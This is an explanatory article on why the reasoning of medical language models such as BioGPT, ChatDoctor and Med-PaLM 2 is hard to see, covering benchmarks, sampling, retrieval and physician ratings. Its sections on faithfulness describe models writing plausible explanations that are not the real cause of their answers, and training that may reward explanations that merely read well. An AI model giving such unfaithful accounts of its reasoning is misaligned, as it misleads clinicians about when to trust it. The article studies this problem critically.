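# Opacity of large language models in medical diagnosis: BioGPT, Med-PaLM 2 and ChatDoctor as case studies

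## Diagnosis, language models and what it means to see the reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A medical language model is one trained, fine-tuned or prompted for medical text or clinical questions. Such a model can name a disease for a written patient case within seconds, but finding out how it arrived at that answer is much harder. Researchers call this difficulty opacity. Three models from 2022 and 2023 are opaque in different ways: BioGPT from Microsoft, ChatDoctor from an academic group and Med-PaLM 2 from Google.

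Opacity matters in medicine because a doctor who acts on a diagnosis needs to know which findings it rests on. A laboratory may later correct a result, or a patient may remember something, and a doctor who knows the reasons for the diagnosis can tell whether it still stands.

### One patient, seen by a clinician

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) made public MedQA, a collection of medical board examination questions. One of its vignettes, which are short written patient cases used as test questions, describes a 27-year-old man who comes to urgent care because urinating has hurt for three days. He and his girlfriend always use condoms, but he had unprotected sex with someone else on a recent trip to Cancun. He has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. He has no fever, no sores on the penis and no tenderness over the kidneys. His urine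 contains white blood cells and leukocyte esterase, an enzyme from those cells, but a urine culture grows nothing.

The US National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) presents diagnosis as a cycle of gathering information, interpreting it and forming a working diagnosis, repeated until the explanation is good enough to act on. With this patient, a clinician might start by summarizing the case in one line: young man, three days of painful urination, recent unprotected sex, white cells in the urine, sterile culture. This summary omits the mother's arthritis. Medical educators call such a line a problem representation, and *How case representations of medical students change during case processing* describes it as a mental summary that new information modifies and enriches.

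The clinician then draws up the differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. Here the list might include chlamydia, gonorrhoea, an ordinary bacterial bladder infection and, much lower down, tuberculosis of the urinary tract. For each condition, the clinician asks what else should be true if the patient had it. An ordinary bladder infection should have grown in the culture, but chlamydia lives inside human cells and does not grow on ordinary culture plates.

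Bayes' theorem gives the size of that step. The odds between two diagnoses after a finding equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the finding's frequency in the first disease to its frequency in the second. In an invented example, chlamydia and bladder infection start out equally likely, and the culture is sterile in 95 of 100 patients with chlamydia but only 10 of 100 with a bladder infection. A sterile culture then moves the odds from 1:1 to 9.5:1 in favor of chlamydia. If those were the only two candidates, the probability of chlamydia would now be about 90 percent. Few clinicians do this calculation at the bedside, but revising a diagnosis follows the same logic.

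Gonorrhoea is still possible, so the clinician orders a genetic test of the urine for both organisms. Treatment may well start before the result arrives. The National Academies point out that clinicians can treat before they are certain, as long as the uncertainty is low enough for them to choose well. The patient's response to treatment then provides further, though rather unreliable, evidence about the diagnosis.

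An experienced clinician may skip most of this. The National Academies distinguish slow, deliberate analysis from fast pattern recognition, and a doctor who has seen hundreds of such men may think "chlamydia" before the patient finishes his story. The doctor might work out the differential in the notes only afterwards. So even before language models, the justification for a diagnosis could differ from how the doctor reached it.

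There is no agreed definition of clinical reasoning. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) give a working definition of it as the process of integrating and updating information, over time and from several sources, to form, revise and justify a picture of the patient's problem and a defensible plan. Students can write down much of this process. On the worksheet in *Fostering clinical reasoning ability in preclinical students through an illness script worksheet*, they record a problem representation, three diagnoses in order of likelihood, a comparison of each with the patient's findings, and a list of tests with the reason for each. A teacher who reads the worksheet can see an error in the reasoning even when the final diagnosis is right.

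### The same text inside a language model

A language model receives the vignette as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software turns each token into a list of numbers. Many layers of arithmetic then combine these lists, so that the numbers for "culture" depend on the "negative" a few words away. The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, determine how the lists combine. Models have hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of weights.

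At the end of the last layer stands a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting the user or developer chooses. Suppose that only two continuations have a real chance, "chlamydia" with a score of 3 and "gonorrhoea" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 88 and 12 percent. At 0.5 they are 98 and 2 percent, at 2 they are 73 and 27 percent, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "chlamydia" approaches 100 percent. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. At any temperature above zero, the same case can therefore get a different diagnosis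 on a second run.

Training sets the model's weights. In pre-training, an algorithm gradually adjusts them so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training text. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions with correct answers. Many developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare several answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make answers that the second model scores highly more likely. Prompting changes only the input text, not the weights. A popular technique is to prompt the model for a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning that it writes out before or with its answer.

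None of this requires a model to form a differential diagnosis. It may compute something that works like one, but the procedure is the same whether or not it does. The weights alone do not show whether it does, because no single weight means "sterile culture" or "unlikely". They determine every answer the model can give but do not explain any of them, much as a complete list of the connections in a doctor's brain would not tell a patient why the doctor suspects chlamydia.

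The written output looks more promising, since it is already in English. Each step in a chain of thought also influences the next, because it becomes part of the text from which the model computes that next step. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likens this to a person thinking out loud. According to the paper, however, the chain counts as the model interpreting itself only if its elements accurately reflect elements of the internal reasoning. Ordinary training does not enforce that condition. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) attributes this to developers rewarding the chain for its final answer, which a model can reach without following the written steps. Human feedback may even make the chain less faithful to the internal reasoning, since people can only prefer the explanation that reads better to them.

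### Outcome and behaviour, plausible and faithful

*Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025), a review of medical language models in the journal *eLife*, distinguishes between reasoning outcomes and reasoning behaviour. A reasoning outcome is the event of reaching a conclusion, such as when a model answers "chlamydia". Reasoning behaviour is "the specific flow of logic" that leads from the available information to that conclusion. Sim and Chen argue that most work on medical models measures the outcome and disregards the behaviour, even though a model can reach a correct conclusion through erroneous reasoning.

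Sim and Chen are ambivalent about written reasoning. They say that recent models that write long chains of thought offer visibility into their low-level reasoning behaviour, but elsewhere in the same review they call such traces an imperfect proxy. Jiang and colleagues score what a response shows on the page, which they call expressed clinical reasoning, and treat whether it reflects how the model produced its answer as a separate question. This stricter usage is safer because it does not assume an answer to a question that still needs testing.

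Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

In the case of the man with painful urination, suppose that a model's training text contained many exam questions in which a holiday and a casual partner pointed to a sexually transmitted infection, and that this association alone produces its diagnosis. When a user asks for the reasons, the model generates the explanation that white cells in the urine together with a sterile culture suggest chlamydia, which does not grow in ordinary cultures. The diagnosis is correct and the explanation is medically sound, but it is a false account of how the model reached its answer,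 because the culture result had no influence.

Then a second man arrives with the same symptoms and the same holiday, but his culture grows *E. coli*, a common cause of bladder infections. A clinician who believed the first explanation will expect the model to change its diagnosis. The model answers "chlamydia" again, because the case still mentions the holiday. The explanation did no harm in the first case, but in the second it misled the clinician about when to trust the model. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They have in mind a comparable situation, in which a judge relies on a model's explanation of why a defendant might reoffend.

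Reading an explanation carefully therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation. So a panel of physicians who rate a model's reasons is measuring plausibility. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights do not show how the system works.

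What would a faithful explanation need, then? Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give four conditions:

- Causal relevance: changing a stated step should matter to the conclusion.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion must really come from the stated steps and not from some ulterior factor.
- Completeness: the explanation leaves out no critical cause.
- Soundness: the steps meet the standards of correct reasoning.

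The imagined chlamydia explanation meets the soundness condition but fails the other three. Soundness fits poorly with the others anyway. Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, yet they concede that a model may reason badly and report its reasoning correctly. A model that wrote "I chose chlamydia because of the holiday" would be giving a poor reason but a faithful explanation, and a clinician could use that explanation to disregard the diagnosis.

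An explanation can meet these conditions without transcribing every calculation. Barez and colleagues want the causally important factors and how they relate. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that nobody will ever find a strictly faithful explanation, since any explanation simplifies and loses something. They propose judging faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or for a given range of inputs. For a medical model, the practical question is how often the stated reasons are the ones that determined its answer, and for which patients.

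### Three obstacles under one word

"Opacity" covers three different obstacles, and a remedy for one can leave the others where they were.

Google has kept the weights of Med-PaLM 2 private, while those of BioGPT are public. When a model's weights are private, outsiders can at most send it questions and read its answers, on the developer's terms. Developers often keep the training data private too, which, as Sim and Chen point out, makes it hard to tell whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or had memorised it. Withholding weights and data is a policy choice that a company could quickly reverse.

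Anyone who runs a model with public weights can record every number it computes while processing the vignette. But publishing the weights does not solve the research problem of working out which of those numbers, if any, represent the sterile culture, and whether they affected the answer.

A model may write fluent reasons for each diagnosis even though nobody has checked whether those reasons determine it. Checking this takes an experiment, such as deleting the culture result from the vignette and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Many such experiments require only permission to query the model many times, not access to its weights. Researchers also need to run the unchanged vignette repeatedly, because sampling alone will sometimes change the answer.

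### What a multiple-choice score records

Developers have mostly reported scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The English part of MedQA has 12,723 questions from real and mock US licensing examinations, of which 1,273 form the test set. Jin and colleagues shuffled the answer options and deleted one wrong option at random from each question, leaving one right option and three wrong ones. A model's accuracy is the share of test questions it answers correctly. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 25 percent.

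For the man with painful urination, the options are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, systemic lupus erythematosus (an autoimmune disease), *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* and *Treponema pallidum* (the cause of syphilis). Jin and colleagues think a model must find the relevant textbook passage, notice the white cells, the positive esterase and the lack of obvious urethral signs, and infer the organism. The benchmark records whether the model chose chlamydia, but not whether it took any of these steps.

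A model could also reach the correct answer by eliminating the other options, since syphilis would normally show a sore, lupus is a strange explanation for three days of pain in a young man, and tuberculosis usually develops slowly. Or it could have memorised the question from its training data. Gonorrhoea, the one alternative that the clinician needed a further test to exclude, is not among the options, so the benchmark does not test the hardest comparison in the case. The vignette's author has also done the clinician's work of deciding what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order.

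This format is fast and easy to repeat, and a score far above 25 percent over more than a thousand questions is not luck. But the score is a coarse measure even of outcomes. Some MedQA questions ask for a single fact, and others describe a patient and ask for a treatment, a mechanism or the next examination, so the score is not a rate of correct diagnoses. It also leaves out the model's uncertainty, so a model that gives chlamydia a probability of 30 percent, just ahead of the other three options, gets the same mark as one that gives it 99 percent.

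## What BioGPT, ChatDoctor and Med-PaLM 2 were tested on, and what the tests left unseen

Only one of the three developers' papers reports a MedQA score. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) reports that Med-PaLM 2 answered up to 86.5 percent of the test questions correctly. BioGPT's best-known score comes from yes-or-no questions about research abstracts, and ChatDoctor's comes from comparing its wording with that of online doctors. The premise that medical language models have strong factual scores but opaque reasoning therefore fits Med-PaLM 2 best. The developers' measurements of ChatDoctor do not establish that it has a strong factual score.

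### BioGPT and the one-word answer

Microsoft Research released BioGPT in 2022. It is a small model, with 347 million parameters, or weights. Luo, Sun and colleagues (*BioGPT*, 2022) used the design of GPT-2, an earlier general-purpose model from OpenAI, and trained BioGPT from scratch on the titles and abstracts of 15 million items from PubMed, the US index of biomedical literature. The training text contained no full articles or hospital records.

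After pre-training, BioGPT could continue text in the style of an abstract. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned it separately for each of several tasks. Three tasks were to extract relations from documents, such as which chemical causes which disease or which drugs interact. Another was to sort cancer abstracts by topic, but none of the tasks was to diagnose a patient.

Other researchers most often cite the result on PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed abstracts. Each item has a question, an abstract as context and a label of yes, no or maybe. In one item, the question is whether family meetings prevent depression and anxiety in people who care for a relative with dementia. The abstract is from a randomized trial with 192 caregivers, 72 of whom developed a depressive or anxiety disorder within a year. The risk ratio between the two groups was 0.98, with a 95 percent confidence interval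 from 0.69 to 1.38. A reader who knows that an interval spanning 1 is compatible with no effect will answer no. But the abstract also includes the statement that the intervention "was not superior to usual care", and a model that has only learned to associate such phrases with "no" will get the same mark.

BioGPT receives the question and the abstract, followed by nine "virtual tokens", which are lists of numbers that are adjusted during fine-tuning. These tokens work like an instruction but don't correspond to readable words. The model then completes a fixed sentence, "the answer to the question given the context is", with yes, no or maybe.

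In 2022, BioGPT completed this sentence correctly for 78.2 percent of the 500 test questions, six points more than the best earlier model. BioGPT-Large, which has 1.5 billion parameters, reached 81.0 percent. Singhal and colleagues give human performance on the benchmark as 78.0 percent, but caution that the test set is small and some of its labels are doubtful. With 500 questions, sampling error alone is about 3.6 points in either direction, so the figures do not show that BioGPT is better or worse at the task than people.

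Luo and colleagues used the "reasoning required" version of PubMedQA, in which the model does not see the abstract's own conclusion. Although this version is meant to require reasoning, the model outputs only a single word in a fixed sentence and gives no reasons. If it gets the caregiver question wrong, the output does not show whether the confidence interval, the question or something else caused the mistake. Luo and colleagues also set the software to always pick the most probable token, so the answer does not show whether "no" was much more probable than "maybe" or only slightly more.

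BioGPT can also generate open-ended text, but Luo and colleagues give only examples of this and no metric. When they entered "The drug that can treat COVID-19 is", BioGPT continued with hydroxychloroquine and added that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it for COVID-19 patients in March 2020, and the European Medicines Agency in April and again in May. Luo and colleagues present this as a success because MedlinePlus, a US government health site, mentions the drug. But neither agency ever approved hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. The FDA issued an emergency authorization in March 2020 and revoked it that June.

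In another example, BioGPT described apricitabine, an experimental HIV drug, as an approved treatment for two blood disorders, and Luo and colleagues praised the description for being specific. A handful of examples is too few to estimate an error rate, but these two show that the fluency of such text is a poor guide to its accuracy.

Because BioGPT's weights are public, outsiders can see the probabilities it assigns to yes, no and maybe, which the accuracy score leaves out, and can examine the calculations behind them. However, BioGPT was not trained to diagnose patients.

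### ChatDoctor and its resemblance to doctors

ChatDoctor writes replies to patients, which can include a diagnosis and reasons for it. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model from Meta with seven billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the model on 52,000 instructions and responses from Stanford University's Alpaca project to give it basic conversational skills, then on about 100,000 exchanges between patients and doctors from the consultation website HealthCareMagic. The second stage took three hours on six graphics processors.

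Li and colleagues removed very short conversations automatically and filtered out erroneous replies by hand, but they do not explain how they identified the errors. They fine-tuned ChatDoctor on the remaining replies. A doctor on such a site cannot examine the patient and may or may not explain a diagnosis. Fine-tuning on replies that named a disease without giving reasons made ChatDoctor more likely to do the same.

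#### Three prompts and a search

ChatDoctor can also look things up. Li and colleagues built a database of diseases from MedlinePlus, with the symptoms, tests and treatments for each, and they also let the system search Wikipedia. The procedure uses three prompts:

1. The first prompt contains the patient's question and asks ChatDoctor for the keywords that would best help to look up an answer. For the man with painful urination, it might produce "painful urination", "unprotected sex" and "white blood cells".
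2. Search software finds texts that contain these keywords, cuts them into equal sections and ranks the sections by the number of keyword matches. ChatDoctor receives the top five sections one after another, each with an instruction to select the information that will help to answer the question.
3. The last prompt combines the original question with the selected information and asks for an answer.

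Anyone who runs the system can save the text from each step. Suppose the keywords for this patient leave out the sterile culture, and all five sections are about ordinary bladder infections. If ChatDoctor then diagnoses a bladder infection, a clinician can find a likely source of the error in the saved text, and can also check a statement in the reply against the section it appears to come from.

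However, the records do not show whether the retrieved text determined the diagnosis, since ChatDoctor might name the same disease without it. Running the last prompt again without that text would test this, but Li and colleagues report no such comparison. They suggest that a future version could learn to choose between the knowledge in its weights and the retrieved knowledge, or to present both. The 2023 version does not indicate which source an answer came from.

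The saved text shows which facts ChatDoctor selected, but not why it selected them. A database entry on chlamydia also doesn't show whether a particular man is more likely to have chlamydia or gonorrhoea. Li and colleagues demonstrated the search by asking how to test for mpox, how to treat an ear inflammation, and what the drug Daybue is for. A page can supply the facts needed to answer these questions, none of which requires a diagnosis.

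#### How BERTScore works

For their quantitative test, Li and colleagues took about 10,000 conversations from iCliniq, another consultation website, and treated the doctors' replies as the correct answers. They measured how closely replies from ChatDoctor and from ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, resembled the doctors' replies. The measure, BERTScore, uses an older language model called BERT to turn each token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction.

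Let r(1) to r(m) be the lists for the doctor's reply and c(1) to c(n) those for the model's reply. Then:

Precision: P = (1/n) Σ max cos(c(j), r(i)), where the sum runs over the model's tokens and the maximum over the doctor's

Recall: R = (1/m) Σ max cos(r(i), c(j)), where the sum runs over the doctor's tokens and the maximum over the model's

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision falls when the model's reply includes things with no counterpart in the doctor's reply, and recall falls when it lacks a counterpart for things the doctor wrote.

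ChatDoctor's average F1 was 0.8446, and ChatGPT's was 0.8406. The difference of 0.004 is less than a third of the spread between individual replies, about 0.014. Li and colleagues report a p-value with more than a hundred zeros after the decimal point, but with thousands of replies, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant if it is consistent.

Nearly all of ChatDoctor's advantage comes from precision (0.8444, against 0.8370 for ChatGPT), as recall was almost the same (0.8451 and 0.8445). ChatGPT's precision could be lower simply because it adds more general advice that the online doctors leave out. ChatDoctor had also learned from doctors on a similar website, so it may have picked up their greetings and phrasing. BERTScore cannot distinguish these effects from better medical advice.

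#### The one-sided headache

One patient in the test data has a heavy cold and a headache behind the right eye and in the temple, which gets worse with coughing or bending over. The patient has had the same headache twice before, most recently about four months earlier, and is afraid of a brain tumor. The iCliniq doctor thinks sinusitis is more likely, citing the cold and cough, and orders scans. ChatDoctor also names sinusitis, while ChatGPT suggests a tension headache or a migraine. Li and colleagues write that ChatDoctor "accurately proposed sinusitis" and that ChatGPT failed to match the doctor.

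ChatDoctor's reply is 67 words long and contains a greeting, reassurance about the tumor, the diagnosis, a test and a treatment. Suppose it said "migraine" instead of "sinusitis". As a rough illustration, count each word as one token and assume that this word's similarity to its best match in the doctor's reply drops from 1 to 0.8. Precision then falls by 0.2/67, or about 0.003. The diagnosis is completely different, but the score has moved by only about a fifth of the normal spread between replies. Dropping the greeting could lower the score by as much, because the measure gives no extra weight to the word on which the patient's treatment depends.

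A low score doesn't necessarily mean a wrong diagnosis either, because the doctor may be wrong. The iCliniq doctor never examined this patient and told them that tumor headaches occur on both sides of the head, but such headaches can be one-sided. Three similar one-sided headaches over several months would also fit migraine, and the patient mentions a cold only with the latest one. ChatGPT's answer is defensible, but BERTScore penalizes any departure from the doctor's text.

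ChatDoctor's reply gives no reason for preferring sinusitis. It dismisses migraine in one awkward sentence and does not mention the cold or the pain on bending over. In another example, about sudden blurred vision, ChatDoctor does cite the patient's earlier retinal detachments as a reason. Li and colleagues did not score the reasons ChatDoctor gave or test whether they influenced the diagnosis.

Their own comparison of diagnoses is also informal. For a patient with a white lump near the tonsil, they write that the doctor and both chatbots suggested enlarged lymph nodes. The doctor's printed reply mentions a possible tonsil stone but not lymph nodes.

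Li and colleagues do not report ChatDoctor's accuracy on examination questions or how many diagnoses it got right. They say it is for academic research only and warn that it can give wrong answers. They released the code, the conversations and the weights, which makes ChatDoctor much easier to study independently than Med-PaLM 2. An outsider could, for instance, remove the mention of the cold from the headache case and see whether ChatDoctor still answers "sinusitis".

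### How Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5 percent

Google announced Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023 and described it in a preprint that May. The model is based on PaLM 2, then Google's newest general-purpose language model. Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned it on a mixture in which multiple-choice medical questions made up three quarters of the weight, split equally between MedQA's training questions and MedMCQA, a collection from Indian medical entrance exams. The remaining quarter consisted of consumer health questions with long answers. There were only 64 of these, so fine-tuning repeated each one many times.

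The well-known score of 86.5 percent comes from a variant of Med-PaLM 2 that Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned only on MedQA and did not prepare for consumer questions. The unified model, which they prepared for both, scored 85.4 percent. The difference is about 14 of the 1,273 test questions, which is within the margin of error, but the record exam score and the long answers that physicians later rated came from different versions of the model.

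#### From one answer to 44 explanations

The score also depends on how the developers prompted the model. With few-shot prompting, the input started with five solved questions, and the model answered without written reasoning. The unified model scored 79.7 percent this way.

For the next method, Singhal and colleagues added step-by-step explanations to the solved questions, so that the model would write its own chain of thought before answering. They sampled 11 explanations and answers for each test question and took the most common answer, a procedure called self-consistency. The score rose to 83.7 percent. Because this method added written steps and voting together, the increase does not show how much the steps contributed.

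Their own method, ensemble refinement, reached 85.4 percent. It works as follows:

1. The model writes 11 different explanations, each with an answer, at a temperature above zero.
2. The software puts all 11 explanations into a new prompt together with the question. The prompt describes them as the reasoning of students, warns that some may be wrong and asks for an improved explanation and answer.
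3. The model responds to this new prompt 33 times, again with random variation.
4. The software counts the 33 answers, and the most common one wins.

By the end, the model has written 44 explanations for one question, but the vote counts only the chosen options, so no single explanation may account for the final answer. Suppose that in the case of painful urination, 11 of the 33 second-stage responses choose chlamydia because of the sterile culture, 9 choose it because of the holiday, and 13 choose syphilis. Chlamydia wins by 20 votes to 13, but it would have lost if either of its two groups had been missing. Printing one of the culture explanations next to the answer would give a clinician a neat medical argument, but it would leave out the nine votes based on the holiday, a worse reason, which the answer also needed.

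An accurate account would have to include the counting rule, the distribution of reasons across the 33 responses, and the 11 first-stage explanations, on which each second-stage response depends. Even then, it would not show whether any individual explanation reflects the calculation that produced its answer.

Singhal and colleagues include 11 actual first-stage explanations in their appendix. A man with bladder cancer hears ringing in his ears a week after his first chemotherapy, and the question is how the drug that caused it fights the cancer. All 11 explanations identify the drug as cisplatin. Eight give the correct option, that it cross-links DNA, and two give the vaguer answer that it damages DNA. One describes cisplatin harming hearing by generating free radicals. That mechanism is real, but it explains the side effect, and "generation of free radicals" is one of the wrong options.

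The explanations also contradict each other about the hearing loss. One describes it as usually temporary and another as irreversible, a difference that would matter to the patient. The question does not cover this, so the vote cannot settle it, and the model could repeat either claim alongside a correct answer.

#### Written steps can lower the score

On PubMedQA, the unified model scored 79.2 percent with few-shot prompting, 74.0 percent with chain of thought and self-consistency, and 75.0 percent with ensemble refinement. Singhal and colleagues attribute the ensemble refinement score to the lack of PubMedQA questions in the fine-tuning data. But the same model scored higher without written reasoning, so the missing data cannot be the whole explanation.

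They then tried other prompts for PubMedQA. The best one used three solved examples and no chain of thought, and it scored 79.8 percent in a single run. Voting over 11 runs of this prompt raised the score to 81.8 percent, the model's best PubMedQA result and four more correct answers than BioGPT-Large. Since voting helped here, the written reasoning steps are a more likely cause of the earlier drop than voting. The steps may have led the model to wrong answers, or the examples may have been poorly suited to the task.

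On MedQA, the full procedure raised the score by 5.7 points. But the model answered almost 80 percent of the questions correctly without writing out any steps, so most of its exam performance does not depend on a readable explanation.

One of the solved examples in the prompts describes a woman who has been sad and has slept badly since her husband died eight months ago. She has also started to check her door locks five times before leaving home and to count out exactly five pieces of toilet paper. The question is which neurotransmitter her drug treatment should target, and the answer is serotonin. The checking and counting suggest obsessive-compulsive disorder, which doctors commonly treat with drugs that act on serotonin. The example's explanation leaves out both habits and instead gives as reasons that serotonin improves mood and might also help her appetite and sleep.

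This explanation was one of the examples in the prompt that showed the model how to reason. It reaches the right option but leaves out the most distinctive findings in the case. Like the other examples, it begins with a phrase about referring to authoritative sources, although the model had none to consult during the test. A model that imitates such examples can learn the style of a reasoned answer without learning to use the evidence.

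### Had the model already seen the questions?

Unlike outsiders, Google had access to PaLM 2's training text, so it could check whether Med-PaLM 2 had memorised the test questions. Singhal and colleagues searched this text for each multiple-choice question and counted it as overlapping if the whole question, or at least 512 consecutive characters of it, appeared in a training document.

Only 12 of the 1,273 MedQA questions overlapped. The model answered 11 of these correctly (91.7 percent), compared with 85.3 percent of the others. Twelve questions are too few for a meaningful comparison, and too few to have raised the total score much. With a looser limit of 120 characters, 142 questions overlapped, and accuracy was 85.9 percent on these and 85.3 percent on the rest. This is good evidence against large-scale copying of the MedQA questions.

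Other benchmarks overlapped far more with the training text. It contained 48 of the 100 medical genetics questions in MMLU, a general collection of exam questions. On MedMCQA, the model scored 75.0 percent on overlapping questions and 70.5 percent on the others, a difference unlikely to be chance. With the 120-character limit, the model also scored ten points higher on overlapping questions in MMLU's professional medicine set. Singhal and colleagues write that only one benchmark showed a significant difference under this limit, but the confidence intervals in their table exclude zero for both MedMCQA and professional medicine.

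The researchers acknowledge that they searched for the questions without the answer options, and could not reliably tell which training documents also gave the correct answer. An exact text match would also miss a paraphrase of the same case. The search covered only the text used to train PaLM 2, whereas the fine-tuning data deliberately included more than 10,000 MedQA questions of the same type. Med-PaLM 2 had probably not memorised the test, but it may have learned which phrases usually go with which answers. A later section looks at experiments that test this by changing exam questions.

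### What the physicians compared

Because exam scores were not enough, Singhal and colleagues also had physicians judge longer answers. They built on the rating method from *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, the 2023 *Nature* paper on the first Med-PaLM. The largest comparison used 1,066 consumer questions. For each question, raters saw one answer from Med-PaLM 2 and one from another physician, without knowing which was which. The raters came from a pool of 15 physicians in the US, the UK and India.

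For each pair, the rater chose the better answer or declared a tie on nine axes:

- agreement with medical consensus
- reading comprehension
- recall of knowledge
- reasoning
- inaccurate or irrelevant content
- omission of important information
- demographic bias
- severity of possible harm
- likelihood of possible harm

Raters judged reasoning by answering the question "Which answer demonstrates better reasoning step(s)?" A note in parentheses defined this as "correct rationale or manipulation of knowledge for answering the question". They preferred Med-PaLM 2's answer in 73.0 percent of cases and the physician's in 8.4 percent, and called the rest a tie. Med-PaLM 2 also did better on seven other axes. It did worse only on inaccurate or irrelevant content, where raters faulted its answer in 26.6 percent of cases and the physician's in 14.1 percent.

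As worded, the axis covers the reasoning that an answer demonstrates, so it measures how plausible that reasoning is, not how faithful it is to the process that produced the answer. The questions also required little diagnosis. Two of those printed by Singhal and colleagues are "Can incontinence be cured?" and "What is the best cure for typhoid?" A good answer to either explains a condition in general terms, without weighing a particular patient's findings.

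The procedure also differed for these long answers. Singhal and colleagues set the temperature to zero and did not use ensemble refinement, which they considered too computationally demanding for anything except the multiple-choice tests. The exam score and the physicians' preferences therefore come from two different ways of running the model.

Length may have influenced the ratings. On a smaller set of 140 questions, the median answer was 794 characters for Med-PaLM 2 and 337.5 for physicians. A longer answer has more room for facts, visible reasoning steps and errors, which would fit the result on all nine axes. When physicians rated the answers to these 140 questions one at a time, they reported evidence of reasoning in 97.4 percent of ratings for Med-PaLM 2 and 97.1 percent for physicians. The clear preference appeared only when raters saw two answers side by side. Direct comparison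 may detect real differences that single ratings miss, or it may favor whichever answer looks more thorough. The study did not match the answers for length, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Singhal and colleagues mention length among their limitations. They also say that their rating scheme has not been formally validated, that each physician wrote only one answer per question, and that the physicians had no specific clinical scenario to write for. They did not measure how much raters disagreed in the side-by-side comparison.

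The evaluation also did not include conversations or let the model gather further information, and this limitation matters more for diagnosis. If someone asks whether a symptom is worrying, the best response may be to ask for their medical history. The man with painful urination needed a test for gonorrhoea, and none of these ratings measured whether Med-PaLM 2 would ask for one.

### The 2025 version and access to the model

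The peer-reviewed version, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu et al., 2025), appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. It kept the main exam scores and added confidence intervals. The interval for Med-PaLM 2's 86.5 percent on MedQA runs from 84.5 to 88.3 percent. That range includes the 86.1 percent scored by GPT-4-base, an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4, so the two models were practically level on this test.

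The 2023 preprint reported that on the 140 questions, physicians found significantly more evidence of reasoning and significantly less incorrect reasoning in Med-PaLM 2's answers than in those of the first Med-PaLM (p = 0.030 and 0.032). In the 2025 version, Singhal and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction and found no significant differences on these questions. The physicians had rated 12 aspects of each answer, and the more aspects researchers compare, the more likely it is that one of them will differ by chance. The correction accounts for this by dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.004 here.

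Med-PaLM 2's developers also added a method called chain of retrieval, in which the model searches for sources step by step and bases its claims on them. They tried it in a pilot study with real questions that specialist physicians had sent to a consultation service during patient care. Specialists preferred the model's answers to those of generalist physicians 65 percent of the time, while generalists rated the two about equally. Both groups preferred the specialists' answers to the model's about 60 percent of the time.

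These questions are closer to clinical work than "Can incontinence be cured?", and the comparison with specialists sets a higher standard. But the original service had answered them by analysing data from groups of patients and writing a report. The pilot therefore tested the model's ability to supply medical evidence more than its ability to diagnose an individual. As with ChatDoctor's search records, a reader can check a claim against the retrieved sources, but the sources do not show that the model took the claim from them.

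*Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology* did not test Med-PaLM because the public had no access to it. According to Google Research's *Med-PaLM* web page, Med-PaLM 2 became one of the models behind MedLM, a family of healthcare models that Google offered to its cloud customers. A separate successor, Med-PaLM M, also handles medical images, health records and genetic data. The same page warns that using a language model to diagnose or treat an illness could do much more harm than using it to look up information about a disease. An outside team would need the original model to repeat the 2023 tests, and access to a later commercial product would not necessarily provide it.

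### The three models side by side

The scores in this table measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the models. PubMedQA is the only benchmark with developer-reported results for two of the models.

| | BioGPT | ChatDoctor | Med-PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and date | Microsoft Research, 2022 | Academic group, 2023 | Google, 2023; journal version 2025 |
| Starting point | GPT-2 design, trained from scratch; 347 million parameters | Meta's LLaMA-7B; 7 billion parameters | Google's PaLM 2; Singhal and colleagues give no size |
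| Medical training text | 15 million PubMed titles and abstracts | About 100,000 online consultations | Mostly multiple-choice exam questions, plus 64 long answers |
| Main result | 78.2% on PubMedQA (2022); 81.0% for BioGPT-Large | BERTScore F1 of 0.8446, against 0.8406 for ChatGPT (2023) | 86.5% on MedQA for a specialised variant, 85.4% for the unified model (2023) |
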